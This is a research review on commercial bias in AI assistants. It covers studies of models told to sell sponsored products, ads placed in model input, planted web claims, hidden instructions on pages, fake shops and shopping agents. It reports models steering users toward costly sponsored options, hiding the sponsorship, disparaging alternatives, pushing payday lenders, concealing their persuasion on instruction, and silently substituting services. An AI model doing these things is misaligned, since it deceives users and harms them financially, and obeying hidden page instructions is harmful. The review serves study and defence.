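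### Prompts and other models

These experiments are weak evidence about how an ordinary assistant treats its users. Even the AI experts with no stated objective had instructions to play a role and find a strategy. In the one-round games without liability, the prompt also reminded them that they would never meet the client again and had no legal obligation to solve the problem. The two sides were called Player A and Player B, with no mention of a patient or car owner. Every expert also got a perfect diagnosis for free, so the games test honesty but not competence.

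Each study also depends on one model. Erlei tried Claude Opus, GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, but they had trouble following the game and often gave nonsensical reasons for their choices. No one seems to have rerun the GPT-5.1 study with models from other developers.

The closest comparison is *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-4o for both sellers and buyers in a simulated online shop, where buyers could judge an item's quality only after buying it. A seller earned 4 on an honest high-quality item and 6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. With only ratings to restrain sellers, buyers received about 46 misdescribed items per run. In other runs, sellers could back a high-quality claim with a deposit of 8, which a deceived buyer could collect for a fee of 1. Misdescribed sales fell to 14 per run, and both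 sides earned more.

This fits the liability results but adds only modest support, because each condition had only five runs and the model struggled with Erlei's game. Cheating is also easier to deter with the deposit than with liability for a credence good such as surgery, because a patient who can't tell that an operation was unnecessary will never challenge it. In the shop, misdescribing a low-quality item earns 2 more than honestly selling a high-quality one but risks 8, so the deposit deters cheating once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. Even there, the deposit made little difference when Lei and colleagues sent the sellers messages about a price war.

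### What a written objective is worth

A client or regulator can read an AI's objective before the AI does anything, if the objective is written as text, but they can't do this with a human expert. In Erlei's markets, experts who made their own decisions lost clients once clients could see the objectives that other experts had chosen for their AIs. If operators could make such disclosures credible, clients could recognise an honest expert without understanding margins or waiting for a bad outcome.

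In the experiment, the disclosures were credible because Erlei ran the AIs and showed clients the AIs' actual objectives. In an ordinary market, an expert with a selfish AI could claim that it maximises the combined payoff. Erlei points out that, without regulation, every expert would have a reason to make this claim. Clients would learn to ignore it and go back to comparing prices.

A true disclosure can mislead as well. Under liability, Claude with the combined-payoff instruction overcharged 92% of the time. This was consistent with its objective, because overcharging moves money from the client to the expert and leaves the total unchanged. With the fairness instruction, it billed honestly under liability, but under verifiability it undertreated about half of the clients with big problems. Few clients would have guessed either result from reading the objective. Someone therefore has to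 check that the published instruction is the one in use and test what the AI does with it.

### When nobody can judge the AI itself

So far we have treated the AI as an expert that knows the right treatment and may hide it. Users may also be unable to judge how good the AI is. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) finds that people sometimes underuse beneficial AI and sometimes rely too much on deficient systems.

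Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, model what this does to competition between AI companies. Each of two firms offers either a basic model or a more reliable one, which is slower and costs more to develop and run. A firm with the reliable model can pay for truthful certification, which includes audits and published test results. Only some users understand the certification and take reliability into account when choosing. The others go by price and speed.

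Suppose reliability is worth 10 to each user, but the reliable model's slower answers reduce that benefit by 2 and the model costs 3 more per user to run. Switching one user to it creates a net benefit of 5, before development costs. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, users value the reliability at 3 on average. After subtracting 2 for slowness, they see an advantage of 1, which does not cover the extra running cost of 3. Neither firm then offers the reliable model, even if developing it is free, an outcome Zhang and colleagues call a quality trap.

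Certification can end the trap only if enough users understand the certificates. If clearer certificates raised the share who do from 30% to 60%, the reliable model's perceived advantage would be 4, enough to cover its extra running cost of 3. Liability works even if nobody reads a certificate. If the basic model's maker expected to pay 3 per user in compensation for harm, the basic model would lose its cost advantage, and the reliable one could be profitable if development was cheap enough. A minimum quality standard forces both firms to offer the reliable model. That makes sense for medical advice, but it also takes away a fast, cheap tool from people who only want help with a birthday poem. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these instruments are not interchangeable and suggest combining them, for example by reducing liability for firms that pass an audit.

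The conclusion is sensible, but it rests on some generous assumptions. Certification in the model is always truthful, which leaves out certifiers that depend on the firms they examine. Users who don't understand certificates also draw no conclusion when one is missing. If some of them became suspicious, disclosure would work better than it does in the model. Everyone uses one of the two AIs, so liability can't drive users away by raising prices. Neither firm can build a reputation because the model covers only a single period.

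The treatment of liability is the hardest to accept. Each use of the less reliable AI model carries a fixed expected liability cost, as if courts could find a predictable share of the harm. But the analysis assumes from the start that users often can't tell when an answer was wrong, and people who don't know that an AI harmed them won't sue. The firms in the analysis also choose only how reliable to make their AI models. They never cheat, and nobody pays them to favour a product.

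## What happens when someone pays to influence the assistant's answer?

A sponsored recommendation is one that the operator favours because someone pays for it. Insurers, fund companies and drug makers paid human advisers in similar ways long before AI assistants existed, and economists have worked out how such payments affect advice.

### What a commission changes

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model an adviser who can send a client to either of two sellers. The adviser cares somewhat whether the product suits the client, for instance because a bad sale could lead to a complaint, but also collects a commission from whichever seller makes the sale.

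In a simplified version, exactly one of two products, A and B, suits the client, and recommending it is worth 10 to the adviser. If both sellers pay the same commission, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to fit. Now suppose A's seller pays 4 more. If q is the probability that A fits, recommending A is worth 10q + 4 to the adviser and recommending B is worth 10(1 − q), so the adviser recommends A whenever q is above 30%. The extra commission changes the advice only when A has a 30 to 50% chance of fitting. Either product could plausibly suit these clients, so the bias is hard to prove in any single case.

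Inderst and Ottaviani find that commissions can have benefits. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay more, so commissions can steer clients towards the product that is cheaper to supply. Capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can therefore reduce the total gain from trade. For clients, this is a weak defence of commissions unless the lower cost also leads to a lower price.

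### Why a ban can backfire

Even a firm that sells only one product can profit from recommending it to people it doesn't suit. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a firm with two kinds of customer. Flexible customers all value the product equally, while picky customers value it highly if it suits them and very little if it doesn't. The firm knows which picky customers the product suits and can send each of them a personal recommendation, but it can't charge the two groups different prices in the same shop.

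Suppose a product costs 75 to supply, and 70 of 100 customers are flexible and 30 are picky. Flexible customers value it at 90. Picky customers value it at 110 if it suits them and 30 if it doesn't, and it suits half of them. At a price of 90, honest recommendations give the 15 picky customers it suits a bargain. This lets the firm also recommend the product to 5 picky customers it doesn't suit. The 20 picky customers who receive a recommendation then value the product at 90 on average, so they are still willing to buy. The firm makes five extra sales to people who each pay 90 for something worth 30 to them.

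With these numbers, banning the inflated recommendations works well. The firm keeps its price at 90, customers gain 300 in total, and the firm loses 75.

The result changes if 54 of the 100 customers are picky, and a ban can backfire. Without a ban, the firm again charges 90 and inflates its recommendations, which leads to nine unsuitable sales. With a ban, it earns more by raising the price to 110 for picky customers with a good match and selling to the flexible ones separately, through a less convenient channel that has no recommendations. If the inconvenience costs each of the 46 flexible customers 10, it wastes 460 in total. The nine unsuitable sales would have wasted only 405, because each product costs 75 and is worth 30.

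In this example, however, the firm bears the whole loss. Customers as a group break even with or without the ban, but the ban prevents anyone from paying 90 for something worth 30. A regulator that aims to protect users could reasonably accept that result.

Peitz and Sobolev find the same inflation when a separate intermediary makes the recommendations and charges the seller a fee. Inflation is less common if customers can get the recommendation and then buy directly from the seller. They assume that customers know how often recommendations are inflated and discount them accordingly. Users of an AI assistant don't know how often this happens, so inflated recommendations could leave them worse off on average than the model predicts.

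### When the operator tells the assistant to sell

The operator, not the AI assistant, receives the commission and has to change the assistant's advice in return. The simplest way is to add a line to the assistant's instructions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works on 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books.

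Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an assistant built on one of five American and Chinese models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

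The task had five versions. In two, the sponsored books simply came first, either in the search results or in the assistant's row of suggestions. In the other three, the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. In one of these three, they also added a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and in another they told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
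|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion score zero.

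Placement alone had little effect. In search, the result was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and switching to conversation added about 4 points, which could also be due to chance. The large increase came only when the researchers told the assistant to sell. The five models didn't differ significantly from one another.

When the assistant was told to persuade and no labels were shown, only 22% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. Telling the assistant to hide its intent roughly halved both the sponsor's gain over chance and the detection score.

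Salvi and colleagues then compared how the assistants described sponsored and other books. Nearly every sponsored book got superlatives and emotional language. The assistants were much more likely to add caveats to other books or dismiss them with a flat sentence or two. Outright false claims were rare. Caveats about other books were the strongest predictor that a reader would choose a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of other books and then by tailoring the pitch to the reader. Praise did not predict that choice, but nearly every sponsored book received it, so the data could hardly have shown an effect. These are associations, because the assistants chose their own tactics and may have replied differently to readers who were already leaning towards a sponsored book.

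If sponsored recommendations work by disparaging the alternatives, checking an assistant's claims about the recommended product won't reveal much. Every sentence about the sponsored book may be true, while the harm comes from a lukewarm sentence about a book the reader would have enjoyed more.

To test whether people stood by their choices, the researchers let them keep the book or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer kept theirs in each of the persuasion versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had created genuine conviction, but roughly two-thirds of people gave up books that cost $7.40 on average for a dollar. It seems more likely that many didn't much mind which book they got, which would also have made them easy to steer. The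 researchers had also asked them not to look the books up online.

Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, they were as likely to be good as any others, which limits what the study can show about harm. A real sponsor may have a worse product or a higher price. But it could also match its products to each reader and might do better than 61%.

### When the operator only suggests it

An operator may prefer a softer instruction, partly because a command to persuade would be damaging in court. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant whose company earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but didn't require it. A user then asked for help with a trip, and the assistant could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

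Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the researchers examined how the assistant handled the sponsored alternative. The table shows five of the newer models. Its last two columns come from the second test and count only the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. The ranges cover richer and poorer users, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning where both were available.

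| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described it more favourably | Didn't mention the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The models differ widely, and none is best on every measure. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to push the sponsored flight but almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight nearly every time but mentioned the sponsorship in more than half of its replies. A buyer or regulator who looked only at disclosure would choose Grok over Claude, even though Grok is the worse adviser.

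Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers in this test, so checking facts would not have exposed the bias. Only a few models, mostly older or weaker ones, often left out the price.

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. An assistant that guesses people's wealth to decide how hard to sell to them is doing what the dentists and computer shops in the undercover experiments did. Although an extra $700 hurts a surgeon less than a cleaner, the surgeon didn't ask to pay more. Even when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one about 21% of the time.

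Two further tests used sponsors other than airlines. In the first, a user asked for help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve it, but several then advertised a sponsored study service that the user no longer needed. In the second, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted the lenders in at most 1% of replies. The nine other models did so in more than 60%, even though their instructions said to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

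*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time. They promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The payday figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from a keyword search that would also count a reply warning against payday loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the error below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

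The flight figure also depends on which separate language model is used to classify what each reply recommended. On the same replies, one scoring model counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, another 65% and a third 71%. Comparisons between the models being tested within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Maier and colleagues also varied the commission for one model, GPT-3.5. Raising it from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, by contrast, a larger commission leads to more bias. The assistant gets none of the money, so the strength of the bias depends mainly on the operator's choice of model and wording of the instruction. An operator could therefore make the advice heavily biased even when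 the commission is very small.

Operators can also instruct an assistant to serve only the customer, but this didn't work reliably in two tests. In Maier and colleagues' test, it lowered the rate at which GPT-4o recommended sponsored options from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even with this instruction, well above their usual rates.

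### Asking for a table

In the flight test, Maier and colleagues tried four short instructions that users could add to their own messages. The most successful was a request for a neutral comparison table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable flight. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models.

The paper's title overstates the table's role, because the same request also told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. Another of the four additions, which asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, cut the rate to 2.4% in the downloadable models. Most of the protection therefore seems to have come from giving the assistant a clear rule for choosing. Telling it to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors was nearly as effective, at 3.7%. Asking it to act as an independent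 travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rate at 20%.

This advice is still useful for buying a flight, a hotel room or a kettle, but much less so for a credence good. Someone who asks for the cheapest acceptable dental treatment lets the adviser they are trying to control decide what is acceptable, which is the hard part. A table of treatments has the same weakness, because the assistant chooses which ones to list and states how well each one works. The flight test had an obviously right answer because it offered only two options, with similar schedules and very different prices.

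Maier and colleagues argue that schools should teach people to ask such questions, and that price-comparison sites will limit how much a sponsor can overcharge. Teaching this in schools is cheap and sensible, but comparison sites are less reassuring because many earn commission from the sellers they list. Maier and colleagues don't expect either remedy to protect someone in financial distress who is told to take out a payday loan.

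### An advertisement in the assistant's input

An ad can also influence an assistant without any instruction to favour the sponsor. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors. In some runs, the researchers placed a real drug ad, clearly labelled as an ad, immediately before the case and changed nothing else. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it.

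The effect also varied by developer. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the study, reports increases of more than 20 points for Google's three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time.

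The ads mostly shifted choices between drugs that were all medically acceptable. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unproven supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This is reassuring about safety, but it also fits the commission example, in which the payment affects the recommendation only when the options are about equally good. A doctor who reviewed any one of these answers would probably find nothing wrong with it. To see the bias, someone would have to compare many answers with and without the ad.

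Little in the answers would alert a reader to the ad's influence. When the models explained their choice in their own words, only 29.9% of the explanations mentioned the ad. According to Jeannot, when the models chose the advertised drug, their answers repeated 53% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19% in the other answers, and expressed no more or less confidence than usual. A patient would mistake the manufacturer's arguments for the assistant's own reasoning.

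The researchers put the ad into the text that the model received. An ad that appears on the user's screen but never reaches the model can't alter its recommendations. It therefore matters a great deal whether an operator keeps ads out of the model's input, and users can't see whether it does. The researchers didn't examine whether the altered recommendations changed anyone's prescription, and they tested general-purpose models, not specialised medical tools.

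### What a label tells people

The book experiment tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell users about the sponsorship. In one version, participants read a warning that the assistant would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label throughout. Of these participants, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who saw no warning or labels. The difference is not statistically significant, but the published margins of error are consistent with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points. The two versions also ran about three weeks apart, which makes the comparison less certain. Even a 12-point reduction would have left sponsored books with most of their advantage over chance.

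Labeling the sponsored books didn't change how the assistant argued, except that it occasionally tried to present the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Participants could see that someone had paid for a book, but not that the assistant's faint criticism of the book next to it was also meant to sell the sponsored one.

More specific disclosure has done better, though in a test involving politics rather than shopping. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal this goal. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content came from AI, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and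 the order to conceal its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, by 13.1 points with the AI notice and by 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. The AI notice failed because 98 or 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but on this evidence, that requirement does almost nothing to protect them from persuasion.

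Reading the instructions also made people argue back more and judge the campaign's methods less acceptable. That gives operators a reason not to disclose them unless the law requires it. The experts in Erlei's markets had a similar incentive, because they earned the most when clients did not know that the experts' AIs were selfish.

It is unclear how far the result would carry over to shopping. The warning in the book experiment also told people that the assistant would promote certain products, but it had much less effect. Perhaps seeing the chatbot's exact instructions mattered, especially the order to conceal its goal. Or perhaps people resist persuasion more easily on politics, where they already hold opinions, than when choosing between novels they have never heard of. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment together, so their experiment can't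 separate the effect of each. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to such notices. Even in their experiment, half of the persuasion remained after people had read that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

### What operators say about their own ads

In these experiments, researchers wrote the instructions or inserted the ads themselves, mostly through developer interfaces. None tested an assistant with its real advertisements. The results show what the models can do if an operator uses them this way, but they are not evidence that any operator does.

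OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. When it announced its first tests of ads in January 2026, it said they would appear below the answer, separate from it and clearly labelled, and would not appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. If OpenAI keeps to this, ChatGPT has no counterpart to the instruction to sell or the drug advertisement in the model's input. Its ads would resemble the two placement versions of the book experiment, in which sponsors gained little. Maier and colleagues cite reports that the ad business still reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks.

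Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. According to Maier and colleagues, it introduced the ads on desktop computers in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans at that time for ads in the separate Gemini app. Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant, including requests for advice, to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. This practice does not change the assistant's answers.

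Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The announcement covers Anthropic's own product, but a travel company that builds a booking assistant on Claude writes its own instructions. In the flight test, where the researchers wrote the instructions, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time. Users of such assistants need to know the policies of both the company running the service and the model's developer.

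Company policies can also change. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". A promise to keep ads out of the answers doesn't remove every financial incentive. An operator that sells ads next to shopping questions earns more when conversations turn to shopping, even if no sponsor influences an answer. None of these studies measured whether this incentive changes how assistants respond.

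Outsiders have found some commercial bias in models that nobody had told to sell anything. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, describes a study in which seven code-writing models systematically preferred certain service providers and sometimes silently replaced the service the user had asked for. In another study, models ranked AI products linked to their own developer about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified. The review found only two studies of commercial influence or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither showed systematic steering.

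Models can favour well-known companies by accident, so these biases don't show that anyone paid. To find out whether advertisers influence an assistant's answers, someone would have to compare its answers about the same products before and after the seller starts buying ads. Outsiders usually don't know when each campaign began, although operators do.

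## How can sellers and fraudsters manipulate an assistant from outside?

An assistant can pass on sellers' sales pitches even if its operator takes no money from them. When it searches the web, it bases its answers on pages published by other people, some of whom want to influence what it recommends.

### How an assistant builds a recommendation

Suppose a user asks where to buy a leather handbag. The assistant turns the request into a search query and usually sends it to an ordinary search engine. This retrieval step picks a few pages from millions. The model then reads text from those pages, ranks the candidates and writes an answer, sometimes with links.

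A misleading page can affect an answer only if the search returns it. The model then uses the page's claims as evidence, alongside everything else the search found, and persuasive wording can move a product up the ranking. The written answer may also leave out whatever would have made a human reader suspicious. For example, an article in which a company ranks its own handbags first can become a plain statement that those handbags are the best.

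Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* points out that assistants have to judge new sources on the spot with little information. It cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam. But text written for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers.

### From honest promotion to hidden instructions

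Much of what sellers do to be found is legitimate. A shop that states its prices clearly and adds text descriptions to its pictures helps both search engines and customers. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that search engines recommend some ways of optimizing a page and prohibit others, such as stuffing it with keywords.

A planted claim is a false or one-sided statement that someone publishes where an assistant is likely to find it. An imitation shop copies a real brand's website to take payments or card details. Hidden instructions are text on a page written for the model instead of the human reader. They can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and may treat part of the page as a command. Such attacks can also lower a competitor's ranking. In ordinary search, there was no clear way to do this apart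 from removing links to the competitor, according to *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*.

Good copywriting can raise a product's rank more than technical tricks do. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a product description to raise its rank. Three of them used the ranking model's internal workings to find strings of text that would promote the product. In a list of ten, these strings raised products by only 0.1 to 0.3 places on average, partly because the attacker didn't know the exact instructions the model would receive. The six best ordinary rewriting styles gained 0.7 to 1.1 places, even though the model that did the rewriting had no access to the ranking model. The largest gains came from testing many versions on the ranking model and keeping the best.

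This makes it hard to distinguish promotion from manipulation. A platform can prohibit false claims and hidden text, but it can hardly prohibit a clearer description.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own little-visited website about which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his claims as fact within 24 hours.

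The trick was easy partly because the subject is obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for it, so a single page can dominate the results. The same trick would be much harder with running shoes, which thousands of pages discuss. But people also ask about new products, local tradesmen and unusual medical devices, and an assistant may find only one or two pages about these. Germain says he found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study a company had put online.

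*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test by the search-marketing company Ahrefs in which Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated a planted article's false account of who founded a brand, even though the FAQ on the brand's own website contradicted it. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that, in a test by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs. That figure is the worst case, and Ahrefs and Fractl both benefit if companies worry about what AI says about them.

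### Fake shops in real answers

In September 2026, the brand-protection company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock, and also about international shipping and regional websites. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The Verge reported the results in November, and *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises them.

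*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) covers 6,795 answers from AI assistants, about 9% of which included a risky shop. Of those, 57% recommended the shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the user against it, so about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky shop.

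Podqi sells protection against counterfeits, so it has an interest in a high number. Its count included imitation shops, suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address does no harm until a fraudster takes it over, but a recommendation could then send shoppers to the fraudster. Podqi also used its own questions and didn't measure how many real shoppers followed such links or lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, both in September, so these figures may not hold for long.

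The pattern of errors is probably more reliable than the total. According to Antipov, 16% of answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery included risky addresses, and the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the clothing brand Stüssy's official shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for smaller ones.

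Netcraft, which sells anti-fraud services, got a much lower figure with a narrower definition. In June 2026 it asked four assistants about the login pages of large banks and shops. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% contained a link to a malicious site that was live at the time. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo. Even a rate this low matters for a service with hundreds of millions of users, because one such link can cost someone their savings.

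### How shopping agents choose

When an AI agent also places the order, the user loses the last chance to notice something odd. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to find out what influences such agents. Each page showed eight real products, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers randomly changed positions, prices, ratings and badges, and asked three models to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

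The table shows how each change affects a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The first three rows are the published figures. The last two apply the study's estimates in the same way to a product that moves up from the bottom row.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
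| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Top row with a "Sponsored" tag | 25% | 20% | 11% |

The agents were less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" tag. But sellers buy ads mainly to get a better position, and with two of the three models, the top row helped a product far more than the tag hurt it. The shop's own badge helped somewhat less than the top row with those two models, but far more with Gemini, where a product with the badge could cost 138% more and sell just as well as one without it. Whoever awards the badge can therefore steer a large share of purchases.

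Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Telling them to prioritise price weakened the effect of the badge but left some position bias. The bias could also change without warning. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

Sellers can use these habits without lying. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite the description of one product in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The rewritten products' market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buying agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points.

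These models are now old, and the mock shop had no detailed product pages, but later work has found similar behaviour. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much extra a seller could charge because of each marketing cue. It found that agents responded to some cues but not others and strongly favoured the first product. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites a second experiment that also found a penalty for the "Sponsored" label. In a third, the penalty weakened when the agent's instructions said it worked for a booking platform.

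Newer agents can still fall for crude tricks. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports a November test in which nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping trials. The choice of model matters greatly for this kind of deception, since Claude Opus never bought the fake deal.

### Advertisements delivered through an agent's tools

Agents also get information from external tools, such as services that search for flights or compare prices. Many of these tools use a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool's provider can add an advertisement to the results, and the agent's model reads it along with the rest. The assistant's operator may not know about the ad or receive any revenue from it.

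In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 tool servers that anyone can reach online and found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%). They also examined 122,656 packages of tool software that people install on their own computers, and 52 (0.04%) served ads. The true figures are probably higher, since another 159,724 servers required a login and the researchers sent each tool only a few queries.

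Advertising through tools is still rare, but users would have trouble recognising it. Of the 6,499 ads the researchers found, 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had no disclosure at all. About 65% of the links hid their destinations. Ordinary ad blockers wouldn't help much, because the best-known blocklist matched only 4.5% of the links. The tools adapted their ads to the query and often returned different ones when the user seemed ready to buy.

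The model can leave even an honest label out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose that each ad carry a standard marking with the advertiser's name, the reason for its selection and the link's destination. The program that runs the agent would show this marking directly to the user, whatever the model writes. This is a good way to protect honest labels, but a provider that wants to hide a commission could still leave the marking blank, so someone would have to compare the markings with the links.

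### Detecting manipulative text

The obvious defence is to screen text before the assistant ranks it. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector in which a language model scores each listing for signs of heavy persuasion, such as piled-up endorsements, false urgency and attacks on named competitors. Listings that score too high go to the bottom of the ranking. TopCited.ai, a company affiliated with the study, already uses the detector.

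The researchers tested the detector on 1,152 manipulated texts, some written in the style of customer reviews. One of these review-style texts, in which the reviewer had tried several brands and criticised the others, moved a car hose from tenth place to first. Manipulated items reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the manipulation. The detector reduced the 57% to 7%.

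The detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. If 1,000 of a marketplace's million listings were manipulated, it would catch about 930 of them but also flag about 12,000 honest ones, or 13 honest listings for every manipulated one it caught. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem and record the reason for each flag so that sellers can appeal. This helps a large company, which can assign someone to handle appeals, more than a potter with six listings, who may not even notice that sales have stopped.

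Cruder defenses do more harm to honest listings. Rewriting or shortening every listing blocked about as many attacks as the detector, but between 4.0 and 4.5% of honest items lost a top-three place as a result, whereas the detector displaced only 0.6%. A filter in *Agent Skill Security* (2026) rejected 158 of 177 honest entries in a catalogue of instruction packages for AI agents. It searched for suspicious words, including "post" and "secret".

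A more serious weakness is that the detector checks how a text is argued but not whether it is true. It caught only 2.7% of listings with added statistics, which the rewriting model could make up, and 2.1% of those rewritten to sound more authoritative. It also did much worse outside shopping. On web pages about subjects such as health, law and finance, where users are least able to check claims, it caught half of the manipulated texts written as step-by-step reasoning, compared with 98% on Amazon listings. The detector would also miss an imitation shop that copies a brand's real descriptions, because the copied text has not been manipulated.

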